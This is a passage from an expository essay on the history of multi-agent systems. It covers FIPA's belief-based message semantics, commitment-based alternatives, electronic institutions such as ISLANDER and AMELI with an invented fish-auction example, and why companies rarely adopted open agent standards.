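Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, had made a broader criticism in 1998, arguing that communication is public, so a standard should define messages by facts that other parties can observe. FIPA's definitions dealt with the private states of individual agents and took no account of the society around them. As Poslad recounts, Singh also found that FIPA had no message types for granting permission, imposing a prohibition, or changing a situation by declaration, as an auctioneer does by announcing that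 a sale is open. This was a serious omission for anyone who wanted agents to obey norms, because an auction house could inform a buyer that bidding was forbidden but had no message type for forbidding it.

The belief-based definitions were also poorly suited to ordinary business. They assume that agents are sincere, which Poslad considered unrealistic in e-commerce. They can even rule out honest messages. A buyer that repeats "so, nine euros a kilo" to close a deal violates the definition of *inform*, because it thinks the seller already believes this is the price. The buyer can't use FIPA's *confirm* message instead, because that requires the sender to think the receiver is uncertain.

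### Replacing beliefs with commitments

Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) describe a commitment as having four parts: a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent and a consequent. The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. In their example, a merchant that sends an *offer* becomes committed to delivering the goods in return for payment.

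In the fish trade, a seller's agent might offer a buyer 20 kilos of hake for €180, with payment due by noon and delivery by six in the evening. The offer creates this commitment:

```
C(seller, buyer, buyer pays €180 by 12:00, seller delivers 20 kg of hake by 18:00)
```

If the buyer does not pay by noon, the commitment lapses and nobody has done anything wrong. If the buyer pays at eleven, the seller owes the fish unconditionally. The seller discharges the commitment by delivering at four. If the fish has not arrived by six, the seller has violated the commitment. The seller may delegate the delivery to another wholesaler, but only through an explicit message. An arbitrator can work this out from the offer, the payment record and the delivery note, without knowing what any agent believed.

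Messages can still cross in transit. If the seller withdraws the offer just as the buyer pays, the buyer may conclude that the seller is committed while the seller concludes that it is not. Amit Chopra describes such mismatches, and in 2009 he and Singh published rules for handling commitments without them.

In about 2001 or 2002, FIPA asked for approaches based on public facts instead of mental states, and the philosopher Andrew Jones presented one based on social conventions. Jones and Alexander Artikis recall in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that some key FIPA members were enthusiastic, but that FIPA did not follow up. It made the belief-based definitions a full standard on 3 December 2002.

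By 2011 specialists had settled most of this argument. Chopra and eight colleagues, who had quite different approaches, all agreed that FIPA's semantics was unsuitable for open systems and that commitments were important. But some of them doubted that commitments were enough. Frank Dignum objected that a commitment doesn't tell us how an agent will behave, so an institution may be needed to make agents keep their commitments. Chopra replied that any such institution must be able to recognise a breach before it can respond to one, and that commitments provide a way to do so.

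Jones and Artikis objected on more philosophical grounds that commitments fit promises well but statements less well. If a seller states that a box weighs 20 kilos, then it ought to weigh 20 kilos, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, and the seller has not necessarily promised anything.

Singh wanted researchers to stop looking for a universal set of message types. A price quote is a firm offer in a typical shop, but on a stock market it reports the last trade, and in an auction it may be the bid to beat. He proposed that each community define its own messages and maintain them through a standard procedure. This is a more realistic view of language, but each community still has to write the definitions, and newcomers still have to adopt them.

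### How much this explains

Most builders ignored FIPA's formal definitions. JADE provides FIPA's message types but, as Chopra and colleagues point out, does not implement their semantics. According to Poslad, most developers relied on the informal meaning a message got from its conversation pattern. In an auction script, for example, the purpose of a *propose* message is obvious. FIPA encouraged this by warning that using its language without such a script was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Labrou and Finin called semantics "the least important concern" for people who build agent systems. They were not neutral, since they had worked on KQML, which critics had attacked for its lack of semantics. But JADE's popularity suggests that they were right about builders' priorities.

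Poslad defends FIPA on similar grounds. Developers want to know whether a system performs as expected, and they can test this without proving anything about beliefs. He also sees advantages in the design. Messages such as *refuse* and *failure* work the same way in every application, whereas web protocols each have their own response codes. A message's content can use whichever logic suits the subject, such as a logic of uncertainty for weather forecasts. FACTS, a European project that tried out the early specifications between 1998 and 2000, provided some practical support for this view. The team that built its travel market reported that FIPA had reduced the work of connecting applications. But a team working on its audio-visual application found that conventional developers often couldn't tell an agent's intentions from its desires.

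This defence works for teams that cooperate and can test their agents together. It is much weaker for an auction among strangers, where a buyer can't test the seller's agent in advance and may later need to prove that it broke the rules.

On 6 July 2025, Chopra (2025) was still calling the semantics of FIPA's language and KQML "ill-conceived". He was writing to the web agents group of the W3C, the main standards body for the web, which was discussing how to use multi-agent research in new AI systems. He added that FIPA's conversation patterns covered only a handful of cases, in informal notation, and urged the group not to repeat the mistakes of the past. He was also promoting his own group's alternative, with links to ten papers about it, but his criticism of the semantics is sound.

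Bad semantics did not necessarily keep companies away. A firm running its own agents, such as Telecom Italia, did not need an outsider to verify what those agents believed. Some developers rejected FIPA because of its overhead, before questions of meaning could arise. Researchers also had commitment-based alternatives from around 2000, and industry didn't rush to adopt those either. The slow uptake of these alternatives is not conclusive evidence, because Chopra and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the software tools practitioners would have needed.

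Wooldridge thought in 1999 that interoperability was perhaps the biggest single obstacle to wider industrial use. If he was right, the work of agreeing on vocabularies, names and procedures probably hindered adoption more than the logic of belief did. Anyone trying to connect two companies' agents would have faced this work from the start, whereas unverifiable beliefs become a problem only when there is a dispute to settle. But the vocabulary problem can explain only why attempts at open systems stalled, not why so few companies attempted them.

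The verification problem would have become more serious if open systems had caught on. An auction house can't punish lying fairly if it can't tell a liar from a seller with faulty scales. Rules for LLM agents would avoid this problem if they covered payments, deliveries or messages sent. A rule that depended on what the model believed or intended would still have it, unless someone could reliably read those beliefs and intentions from the model's internals.

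## What did it take to write and maintain the rules of an electronic institution?

An electronic institution avoids the problem of hidden beliefs because its rules refer only to messages that pass through its own software. But somebody has to specify in advance which messages may pass, who may send them and when. The Barcelona group programmed all this by hand for its first fish-market systems in the 1990s, and found it slow and expensive. The group then built ISLANDER, a graphical editor for the rules, and AMELI, which runs any institution written in ISLANDER. These tools removed the need to program each institution, but designers still had to specify its rules.

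### Roles, scenes, links and norms

According to *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004), a designer starts by defining roles and a vocabulary. Outside agents take external roles, such as buyer. Only the institution's own agents can take internal roles, such as auctioneer. The designer also specifies which roles the same agent can't hold, so that an auctioneer can't bid in its own auction.

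Next come the scenes. A scene is one kind of conversation, such as the sale of a box, and many copies of it can run at once. The designer draws it as a graph of the states that the conversation can be in. Each arrow from one state to another carries a message pattern or a timeout, and an agent may send a message only if it matches an arrow out of the current state. Arrows can also carry conditions, for example that a bid may not exceed the buyer's credit. The full definition, from Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, has eleven components:

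```
s = ⟨R, CL, W, w₀, Wf, (WAr), (WEr), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩
```

R is the set of roles, CL is the message language, and W is the set of states. The initial state is w₀, and Wf is the set of possible final states. An agent in role r may enter at the states in WAr and leave at those in WEr. Θ is the set of arrows between states, and λ labels each arrow with a message pattern or timeout and any conditions. The last two components set the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role.

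A second graph, the performative structure, links the scenes. For example, buyers might go from admission to the auction and then to payment. At some junctions an agent chooses where to go next, and at others several agents have to wait and move on together. The designer also decides whether an agent joins one, some or all of the running copies of the next scene, or starts a new one.

Norms carry duties from one scene to another. A buyer that wins a box in the auction scene acquires a duty to pay in the payment scene. Slightly simplified, the norm looks like this:

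```
done(Auction, bid(buyer, box, price))
∧ ¬done(Payment, pay(buyer, box, price))
→ obliged(buyer, pay(box, price), Payment)
```

In words, a buyer that has made the winning bid and has not yet paid must send the *pay* message in the payment scene.

ISLANDER lets the designer draw the graphs and fill in a form for each message pattern, with fields for its type, sender, receiver, content and time. For several years, however, nobody wrote down a method for using it, although the Barcelona group had plenty of experience with its tools. Sierra, Thangarajah and colleagues noted this in *Designing Institutional Multi-Agent Systems* (2007) and proposed eight steps, to be repeated as necessary: roles, a list of scenes, the links between scenes, the conversation in each scene, the vocabulary, the information that the institution must store, the norms, and a final check against the institution's goals.

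Their example was a small travel agency. They began with three roles (customer, travel agent and bank) and ended with eight, partly because flights and hotels needed different conversations. The design had six scenes, including the entrance and exit. One of their goals, that travel firms should be reliable, did not fit any norm or condition in the design. They suggested adding a complaints scene and banning firms that received too many complaints.

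### How AMELI ran the rules

AMELI mediates between each outside agent and all the others. It is itself made up of agents: a governor for each outside agent, a scene manager for each running scene, a transition manager for each junction, and an institution manager that admits newcomers.

To place a bid, a buyer's agent sends it to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager. The scene manager compares the bid with the arrows out of the current state and checks any conditions. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the scene and passes the bid to the governors of the agents that should receive it. Otherwise the bid goes no further, and the governor sends the buyer's agent the reason. In a demonstration by Esteva and colleagues, an agent called BIGWire tried to buy 0 units at €18 each, and AMELI rejected the message.

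Governors also track obligations. A winning bid triggers a rule that adds the payment to the buyer's list of obligations. The same rule creates a temporary rule that clears the obligation when the buyer makes that payment.

AMELI needs no new code for a new institution because it loads the file that ISLANDER produces. Outside agents can be written in any programming language, as long as they can connect to their governor. They exchange FIPA messages with the governor, and AMELI can run on JADE, so electronic institutions partly built on FIPA's work.

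AMELI can stop an agent from sending a message but can't make it send one. If a buyer won't pay, AMELI can only restrict what the buyer does next. In the travel agency, a customer that has made a booking can't leave the institution until it has paid. The designers also wanted to let customers hold unpaid reservations for three days, but under the norm as they state it, a customer's agent would have to stay inside for the whole three days.

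### A small auction and a slow bank

The following auction is an invented example, in plain notation rather than ISLANDER's own. As in Blanes, the price falls until somebody bids.

```
ROLES     buyer (outside agent), auctioneer (staff agent)
TERMS     box, price, credit, cleared (money received from the buyer)

AUCTION   states: ready, open, sold, unsold
  ready → open       auctioneer: offer(box, price)
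  open → open        auctioneer: offer(box, price)   if below last price
  open → sold        buyer: bid(box, price)          if credit ≥ price
  open → unsold      auctioneer: withdraw(box)

PAYMENT   states: due, paid, collected, defaulted
  due → paid         buyer: pay(box, price)          if cleared ≥ price
  paid → collected   buyer: collect(box)
  due → defaulted    clock reaches 12:00

LINKS
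  entrance → AUCTION           all buyers
  AUCTION → PAYMENT            the buyer that won
  AUCTION → exit               the other buyers
  PAYMENT (collected) → exit   buyer
  PAYMENT (defaulted) → exit   buyer, barred from returning

NORMS     (both lapse if the buyer defaults)
  a winning bid obliges the buyer to pay by 12:00
  a winning bid obliges the buyer to collect the box by 13:00
```

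This comes to 31 parts: two roles, four terms, eight states, seven moves, three conditions, five links and two norms. It leaves out sellers, fees, reserve prices, tied bids and the movements of staff. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) specifies a fuller auction scene. That scene alone has five states, seven moves, four conditions and three automatic updates to prices and accounts, and it also assumes that no two buyers bid the same price.

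Suppose a buyer wins a box of hake at ten in the morning and orders a bank transfer immediately, but the bank holds the money until three for a fraud check. When the buyer's agent sends *pay*, AMELI rejects the message because the money hasn't cleared. At noon the scene moves to *defaulted*, and the buyer loses the fish and can't come back. The auction house might have been willing to wait, but its rules give the bank no way to explain the delay.

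One solution is to let the bank confirm that it is holding the money, and to give the buyer until five o'clock to pay. This requires the following changes:

| Kind of part | Added | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Bank | – |
| Terms | Transfer (money the bank is holding) | – |
| States | *Pending*, in the payment scene | – |
| Moves | *Due* to *pending*, when the bank confirms the transfer; *pending* to *paid*, when the buyer pays; *pending* to *defaulted*, at 17:00 | – |
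| Conditions | The transfer covers the price; the money has cleared before the buyer pays | – |
| Links | Entrance to payment, for the bank; payment to exit, for the bank | – |
| Norms | – | The deadline for paying; the deadline for collecting |
| **Total** | **10** | **2** |

One slow bank therefore leads to twelve changes to a specification of 31 parts. The table doesn't include work outside the institution. The owners of the buyers' agents have to program the agents to handle *pending*, and somebody has to persuade the banks to take part.

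These counts are only illustrative, since another designer would get different ones. Moving the noon deadline to five o'clock for everybody would take only three edits, one to the timeout and one to each of the two norms, but any buyer could then tie up fresh fish for an afternoon. Letting a human cashier grant extensions would also be simpler, because the cashier's judgement would replace most of the new rules.

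Specification cost and brittleness can now have more exact definitions. Specification cost is the work that a set of rules requires over its lifetime:

```
specification cost = writing + initial checking
                     + (number of changes × average work per change)
```

Each change also requires checking the rules again. This work is best measured in hours, and counting the parts gives only a rough estimate.

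A specification's brittleness is the proportion of cases in use where it fails, or blocks something the participants would have accepted, because its designers did not foresee the case. If slow banks spoil two sales in every thousand and nothing else goes wrong, the auction's brittleness is 0.2%. The original version takes little work to write but is more brittle than the repaired one, which has 41 parts. Designers can often reduce brittleness by specifying more, but each new part has to fit with all the others.

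### Rules that agents can break

The slow bank did so much damage partly because the auction relied on regimentation. Under enforcement, the obligation to pay might look like this, again in plain notation:

```
obligation         a buyer that wins a box must pay by 12:00
if violated        the buyer owes a 2% surcharge and must pay by 17:00
if violated again  the auction house resells the box and bars the buyer
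```

The buyer with the slow bank would pay an undeserved surcharge but keep the fish. Sanctions can make a specification less brittle, because a badly written rule then penalises an honest participant but doesn't necessarily stop the transaction. However, someone has to set the surcharge, collect it and hear appeals. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that if a system can observe only some misconduct, it may also need a fair procedure for assigning blame and agents to police the rules.

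Several frameworks supported norms of this kind. MOISE+ separates regimented norms from those that agents can violate, and it lets agents interact directly, without sending every message through a central mediator. d'Inverno and colleagues, who were promoting electronic institutions, objected that the MOISE+ implementation allowed only the equivalent of one scene. JaCaMo combines MOISE-style organisational rules with tools for programming agents and their shared environment. In 2OPL, which came from Utrecht, a programmer writes rules that define violations and the sanctions that follow.

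OperA, from Virginia Dignum's 2004 thesis, is more of a design method. Agents agree to social contracts when they join, and OperA relies on them to keep to those contracts. Sierra and colleagues called its norms "non-operational", meaning that they describe behaviour too abstractly for software to apply directly. A later tool, OperettA, helped developers implement such designs, according to *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues.

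The Barcelona group also moved towards enforcement. Fornara and colleagues describe an addition to its tools that tests each message against a separate list of norms and can take corrective action after a violation. They also describe ANTE, a framework from the University of Porto that suits the slow bank well. In ANTE, an obligation has a time window, and if the debtor misses it, what happens next can depend on what the other party wants. A fisherman who trusted the buyer could accept the money at three. The designer therefore no longer has to anticipate every good excuse.

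### When norms conflict or change

Norms conflict when an agent can't comply with all of them at once. The repaired auction would contain a conflict if the designer forgot to rewrite the deadline for collecting the box. The one o'clock deadline caused no trouble under the original rules, because every buyer had either paid or defaulted by noon. Under the new rules, a buyer whose payment is still pending at one o'clock has a duty to collect a box that the payment scene prevents it from collecting.

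ISLANDER might not catch this mistake. Its norm check, as Arcos and colleagues describe it, verifies that an agent can reach the scene where it has to act, but not that it can act in time.

Researchers proposed adding an agent to each scene to keep its norms consistent, and a manager to resolve conflicts between scenes. ANTE borrows the idea of default rules from contract law, so a specific contract can override a general norm. In both cases, somebody still has to decide which norm should take precedence. A more expressive language for norms can help a designer state exceptions precisely, but Alechina, Logan and Dastani (2018) point out that it also increases the computation needed to verify the norms.

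Changing the rules while an institution is running is harder still. AMELI's designers expected people to edit the specification and load the new file. Staff agents could open new scenes from a library, but Fornara and colleagues report that agents had no other built-in operations for changing the specification. d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their framework for changing a protocol or adding scenes in this way. They thought protocols based on commitments might do better.

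Better software would solve only part of the problem. If the auction house loads its new rules at 11:55, someone still has to decide whether buyers who already owe money have until noon or until five. Legislators write transitional provisions to settle such cases, and an electronic institution would need them too.

### What happened in real use

*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes three real cases, the largest of which is Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system. The government designed a prototype in 1995, started to introduce it in 1996 and had the system fully working by about 2002. By law, ministries and state-owned companies such as the oil company Pemex had to use it for purchases and contracts. The government rewrote its procurement regulations as a description of how the system worked.

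Compranet itself ran without software agents, although some suppliers used them to look for contracts. It left many decisions to officials, who could adjust schedules and interpret the rules. Public records, penalties and a central authority for disputes constrained both officials and suppliers. Compranet is therefore weak evidence about systems like AMELI, but it suggests that a large institution can work without a rule for every case, as long as someone has the authority to decide the cases the rules don't cover.

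MASFIT, the fish-auction system, was much stricter. It let buyers use any agent they liked but allowed only the messages in its specification. Its designers started with most of the rules, because the ports insisted on keeping their auctions as they were. The specification still needed nine scenes, including the entrance and exit.

MASFIT also dealt with missed payments outside the software. Each buyer signed a contract with the auction house and set up a credit line or similar guarantee, which the auction house could draw on if the buyer defaulted. A slow bank would have mattered much less there than in the invented auction, because the seller's money did not depend on the transfer. The guarantee let the designers handle a whole class of unforeseen cases without describing each one.

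Noriega has elsewhere described MASFIT as a production system, but in 2006 it was still in user tests. Its commercial launch depended on whether it suited the business model of AUTEC, the company that supplied the auction equipment. He doesn't attribute the delay to the work the rules required.

The third case is the framework behind the Mexican hotel software. Noriega notes that a company that controls its own staff agents can write simpler procedures and let those agents handle unusual situations. An auction house can't do this with strangers' agents, because it doesn't know how they will use the freedom. Leaving unforeseen cases to the agents takes the least work, but it is easier to do in a closed system, so an open system needs more rules, more human officials or more guarantees.

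The Barcelona group continued to improve its tools over nearly twenty years. With AMELI, a single designer had to fix the rules in advance, and human participants had to learn the formal language that agents used. A later version let agents start an institution when they needed one. The next version was entirely web-based, with a much simpler editor and automatically generated screens for human users. Its developers reported that it enormously reduced programming work, but the new editor could express less than ISLANDER. The developers used this version for a music-learning project and for an application in which groups chose images for a virtual exhibition. An unusual case in either would probably do less harm than one in a market where people owe each other money.

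None of these accounts gives the hours spent on a specification, the number of errors found later or the effort a typical change took. Arcos and colleagues wrote that their tools shortened development and made maintenance easy, but they gave no figures and no comparison with ordinary programming. The later claim of an enormous reduction also comes without figures. Almost all the testimony comes from people who built the tools, and they had reason to exaggerate both the faults of each old version and the merits of its replacement. Their testimony is good evidence that the work was hard enough to justify building new tools, but it can't show that the institutions weren't worth the effort.

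### What a written specification was good for

Defenders of electronic institutions could reply that much of this work is worth the effort. Ordinary software has rules too, but programmers scatter them through the code, where they are hard to find and check. An explicit specification lets a computer check for some mistakes before anyone uses the system. ISLANDER checked that every element mentioned in a specification existed, that agents could not get stuck between scenes, that every conversation could reach an end, and that agents could reach the scenes where they had duties. Designers could then test the institution in a simulator with different populations of agents.

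The invented auction would probably pass all four of these checks, because nothing is wrong with its structure. A simulation would reveal the problem only if somebody thought to include a slow bank. In 2012, d'Inverno and colleagues described ISLANDER's checks as incomplete and hard to extend, since programmers had to build in each one separately. Mistakes are easy to miss, even in their own preprint. It says that arrows leading into scenes have a "mode" and arrows leading out do not, but one of its formal definitions reverses this. They had credited type- and syntax-checking software with keeping the specification consistent, but such software can't detect this reversal, because both versions are grammatically correct.

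The case for auditing is stronger because AMELI's monitoring tool displayed every message and movement, including the attempts AMELI rejected. An auction house could use these records to document fraud, and a buyer could use them to find out why its agent lost a box.

Specifications are also reusable. AMELI could run the same file every day, and a designer could adapt it for another port. Arcos and colleagues claimed that after a change, agents would be "ready to plug and play". This is too optimistic for outside agents, whose owners may have written them for the old rules. But if the rules seldom change, even a specification that takes a lot of work can require little work per transaction. If a specification takes 500 hours to write and maintain, that is 18 seconds per sale over 100,000 sales, and five hours per sale over 100.

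Electronic institutions were therefore best suited to processes that people repeat often and rarely change, such as fish auctions. Noriega acknowledged that he had assumed such processes, and that the resulting rules could be unnecessary or even unacceptable elsewhere. Two companies negotiating an unusual contract would have to do most of the same specification work for a single deal, and they could usually settle an unforeseen problem with a phone call.

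## Why did companies and developers have so little reason to adopt them?

Most companies that used agents wrote all the agents themselves or paid one supplier to do it, so they had little use for a language that outsiders' agents could read or rules that those agents had to obey. The best evidence comes from interviews that AgentLink held with developers in the mid-2000s. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) draws on them to describe nine systems. Eight are the applications that Müller and Fischer later followed up, and the ninth scheduled production at a gas company.

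### Nine systems without strangers

| Builder | Customer or funder | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Oriented Software | UK Ministry of Defence | Simulated soldiers whose decisions changed with tiredness or caffeine |
| Eurobios | SCA Packaging | Simulated a cardboard-box factory |
| Magenta | Tankers International | Matched cargoes to a fleet of 46 oil tankers |
| Whitestein | A European logistics company | Planned lorry routes |
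| NuTech | Air Liquide America | Scheduled gas production and deliveries from more than 40 plants |
| Acklin | Interpolis and two other insurers | Exchanged details of car accidents abroad |
| Rockwell Automation | US Navy | Controlled a scaled-down version of a ship's cooling system |
| Combined Systems consortium | Dutch government | Helped to coordinate the response to an imagined chemical leak in Rotterdam |
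| Almende | Pfizer, Rabobank and others | Put callers in touch with somebody who could help |

In many of these projects, the developers ignored existing agent standards and wrote their own message languages and protocols. Magenta's agents represented ships, cargoes and ports in a single scheduling program. Munroe and colleagues explain that a standard language was unimportant there because the program never had to work with anyone else's agents. The Combined Systems developers also made little use of standards. Nine organisations took part, but the project team wrote all the agents.

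A single owner can also write its rules directly into the code. Whitestein's route planner could not break some limits, such as the weight a lorry could carry. It could compromise on other aims, such as delivering as early as possible, but doing so added a penalty that counted against the route. The strict limits resemble regimentation and the penalties resemble enforcement, but a penalty was only a number in the planner's calculation. Nobody had to prove a violation or collect a fine from another company, so the logistics firm would have gained little from a normative programming language.

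Explicit specifications were still useful when they solved a problem for their owner. Tankers International lost a lot of knowledge whenever an experienced scheduler left. Magenta's software kept such knowledge in an ontology that people could edit while the system was running, which impressed the managers. The two companies put about 14,000 hours into the second version of the scheduler, so effort alone did not deter them, but they had no reason to agree on the ontology with anyone else.

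Rockwell considered FIPA closely. Its cooling system had 68 agents on 23 industrial controllers, the rugged computers that run machinery. Rockwell gave FIPA low priority at first because of the overhead. Programmers had to wrap each message in a FIPA message, and the agents had to handle FIPA's logical language, SL. This used up processing time, memory and the developers' effort. SL was also awkward to parse and to turn into the objects that Rockwell's programs used. The company later made its platform more compliant because some of its other applications had to connect separate systems. It suggested using the standards for external messages but not for internal ones. Under that sensible rule, a company with no external messages has no reason to use FIPA.

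Rockwell also gave up on a declarative planning language, in which programmers describe what they want instead of the steps for getting it. Each addition to the language required changing all the related tools, and ordinary procedural code proved more flexible. The language was for plans, not norms, but norm languages are usually declarative too and might have had the same problem.

Some customers did not want their agents to be autonomous. Almende found that talking about agents helped clients understand its product, but that clients worried about unpredictable behaviour they could not control if it stressed the agents' autonomy. Whitestein's clients suspected that a product with too much agent technology was experimental. The explicit rules of a normative framework might have reassured these buyers, but the suppliers had easier ways to do that. Almende kept its agents simple, and Whitestein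 let human dispatchers override any decision.

The interviewees whom Munroe and colleagues thank by name worked for companies that built agent systems, not for their customers, and we learn little about companies that considered agents and decided against them. But because Munroe and colleagues wanted agent technology to spread, their admission that the state of the art in standards appealed to industry less than many had hoped is quite credible.

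### Three insurers and a private network

The insurance system came closest to what FIPA's founders had in mind. When a driver had an accident abroad, insurers in different countries exchanged the details by phone, fax and email, and the Dutch insurer Interpolis could take up to six months to settle a claim. A European directive introduced in 2003 required insurers to settle within three months or face heavy fines. Acklin, a Dutch software company, built a network of agents for Interpolis, KBC in Belgium and R+V in Germany.

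One insurer's agent would send another a request with a car's number plate and insurance details, and the other would reply with a policy number or report that it did not know the client. Acklin based these conversations on a FIPA pattern but sent the messages by ordinary email, because that was the only technology all the companies supported. Acklin decided against JADE, partly because it did not need many of JADE's features and partly because it doubted the platform's robustness.

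Acklin had also considered a central database in Brussels for 28 insurers. This would have been very expensive, and insurers might have used it to look up each other's policies and poach customers. Acklin's agents therefore answered only specific requests from authorised senders, and Acklin could limit how often one company asked another for information. These restrictions were effectively norms, but because Acklin wrote every agent, it could put them in ordinary code, and no insurer needed an electronic institution to police the others' software.

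KBC and R+V joined readily, since the cost was low and they had to exchange data with Interpolis anyway. Interpolis also invited some smaller insurers, but they declined because they had too few claims to save enough money.

### Why a good standard can stall

A message standard becomes more valuable to a company as more of its partners adopt it. *Technology Diffusion* (McKean, Shorter and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of the fax machine, which is not much use to a company until the firms it deals with have one too. It argues that open agent systems have the same problem, because their benefits depend on other people's services already being available.

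By the mid-1980s, the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro had shown that when a product's value depends on how many others use it, buyers' expectations about how many people will use it can decide whether it succeeds. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had shown that an industry can stay with an old standard even when every firm would be better off with a new one, because each firm is unsure whether the others will follow, a problem they called excess inertia.

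A much simpler model than theirs is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose adopting a standard costs a company *c*. The company gets a unilateral benefit *u*, plus a further benefit *b* for every other company that has adopted. If *n* others have adopted, it should adopt when:

```
u + b × n > c,   or equivalently   n > (c − u) / b
```

Imagine 100 companies that would each have to spend €100,000 to adopt a framework. Each adopter gains €20,000 regardless of what the others do, plus €2,000 for every other company that adopts. A company should therefore adopt only when more than 40 others have done so, since (100,000 − 20,000) / 2,000 = 40. If all 100 adopted, each would receive €218,000 in benefits and come out €118,000 ahead. But a company that adopts alone loses €80,000, so nobody starts if each company looks only at how many others have already adopted.

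A lower cost reduces the threshold, but it may still leave nobody willing to go first:

| Cost | Unilateral benefit | Benefit per other adopter | Other adopters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €20,000 | €2,000 | More than 40 |
| €60,000 | €20,000 | €2,000 | More than 20 |
| €30,000 | €20,000 | €2,000 | More than 5 |
| €15,000 | €20,000 | €2,000 | None |
| €100,000 | €110,000 | €2,000 | None |

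At a cost of €30,000, seven companies could profit by adopting together, and seven are much easier to coordinate than 42. Free software such as JADE therefore helped by lowering the cost. But a company has reason to adopt alone only if the cost is lower than the benefit it would get with no other adopters, and a language for messages between strangers offers almost no such benefit.

Rival standards reduce the benefit of adopting. Suppose 60 of the companies are ready to adopt at the original cost. If they all choose the same standard, each has 59 partners and gains €38,000. If they split evenly between two incompatible standards, each has 29 partners and loses €22,000. In 2007, McKean and colleagues listed four organisations whose work on standards was relevant to agents: FIPA, the World Wide Web Consortium, the Object Management Group and the Global Grid Forum. They also pointed out that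 companies can gain by waiting, since new technologies usually become cheaper and less risky. Because of the risks, even telecoms companies, which had paid for much of the research, had rarely put agents on their main networks.

The model unrealistically assumes that every partner is equally valuable. Interpolis handled enough claims with a few insurers to make a small network worthwhile. The three companies could also commit to it together, so none had to go first. This fits another of Farrell and Saloner's results, that firms will switch if they all prefer the new standard and know that the others do too. But companies that know each other can agree on a private format as easily as on a public one. A public standard is worth extra cost only if the companies expect to connect with agents that others have written.

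Nobody seems to have measured these costs and benefits for FIPA, and the network-effect model could explain almost any outcome if we were free to choose the numbers. Fax machines and email also needed many users, and they got them. A network effect can therefore explain a slow start, but a permanent failure must have another cause, such as small benefits, good alternatives, or the lack of anyone with the power to bring companies together.

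### What specialists thought was holding agents back

In the mid-2010s, an IEEE committee on industrial agents surveyed specialists about the obstacles to adoption. Leitão and Karnouskos's *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance* reports 118 valid responses. Half the respondents worked at universities, a quarter in industry and 8.5% in small or medium-sized companies. They rated 55 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

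Managers were particularly concerned about the cost of maintenance and long-term support. Of the 18 managers in the sample, 16 (89%) agreed that this cost affected acceptance, and none disagreed. Only nine thought the same about the cost of migrating from an existing system. But managers made up just 15.3% of the sample.

More than a decade after FIPA had made its message language a full standard, most respondents from industry agreed that industrial agents did not really have any industry standards in practice. Seventeen of the 18 managers preferred solutions based on open internet technology. Leitão and Karnouskos acknowledge FIPA's standards but say they miss many industrial requirements.

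Respondents liked agents in general but were less sure of the business case. Only three of the managers, and 28% of respondents from industry, thought that agents had already proved their business benefit in practice. Fewer engineers and developers (55%) than managers (72%) considered agents mature enough for production. Of all respondents, 59% agreed that other technologies could implement the same concepts. If they were right, many companies could have got similar results without agents, so the benefit in the adoption model should include only what agents add over the next best option.

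The survey is weak evidence of which obstacle mattered most, because respondents tended to agree with every statement. All the statements had average scores of at least 3.3, including the statements that agents were mature enough for productive use and that new or better technologies were needed. The committee also recruited respondents through its own network, agent conferences and mailing lists, so the sample probably includes few companies that had rejected agents. None of the survey's statements were about norms.

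### What researchers gained from

Researchers' incentives often favoured new ideas over dependable tools. Balke, Hirsch and Lützenberger (2013), in *Assessing Agent Applications*, compared the field's stated enthusiasm for applications with what its conferences and journals published. For an earlier version of the study, they counted application papers among the full papers in the main track of the AAMAS conference and found 13 out of 127 in 2006 (10.2%) and eight out of 127 in 2011 (6.3%), although the foundation behind the conference promises in its charter to promote technological practice and foster links with business.

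A drop of five papers could easily be chance. The low share in every year is stronger evidence, although the count leaves out papers that appeared in separate industry tracks. Balke and colleagues object that such tracks often attract only like-minded people. They also report from experience that conferences frequently reject papers about implementation problems such as networking, authorisation and deployment. Their count can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish rejected papers from papers that nobody wrote.

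If they are right, a researcher who spent a year on authorisation and deployment might have had little to publish, even though a company has to solve both before it can let a stranger's agent into an open system. Leitão and Karnouskos suggest that researchers build prototypes to demonstrate particular features and pay less attention to maintaining them or making them reusable by others. Companies then have to finish the work themselves, which raises their cost of adoption. Funding can also run out before anybody finishes the work. The Combined Systems project used 40 person-years of work over four years, but Müller and Fischer found that it had no successor.

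Academic incentives probably slowed adoption but were not the deciding factor. Telecom Italia and Rockwell had the money to build serious tools and built them, but they still had little reason to open their systems to outsiders.

### Were the agents too weak to need governing?

Wooldridge and colleagues put more weight on the limits of early agents, which could not work out what their owners wanted, understand ordinary language, or run strong AI on the computers of the day. Their examples include Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant ridiculed in the late 1990s, and early versions of Siri, which could discuss only a narrow set of topics. They also blame agent platforms that did not fit in with developers' other tools.

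A poor fit with developers' tools made the frameworks harder to adopt, and it would have put companies off however capable the agents were. The other three reasons concern weak agents, and they would explain why there was so little demand for norms. Norms are most useful for agents that can choose between many actions, including some that other people would object to. Acklin deliberately gave its agents minimal intelligence and no ability to negotiate. An agent that looks up a policy number and sends it back can malfunction, but ordinary testing and access controls can deal with most of the risk.

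This explanation works well for personal assistants, which were among FIPA's first four applications, but less well for business agents. An assistant that books flights has to understand why its owner would hate a nine-hour stopover, while a fish buyer's agent can work from a price limit and a shopping list. Google's AdWords agents were capable enough to bid in a very large market, yet one company still designed them all.

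Agents were also kept simple partly by choice. Almende's clients were afraid of losing control, and its simple agents reassured them. If other suppliers kept their agents simple for the same reason, sophisticated agents were lacking partly because there was no trusted way to govern them.

The adoption model helps to separate the two explanations. Let *N* be the number of companies that could adopt:

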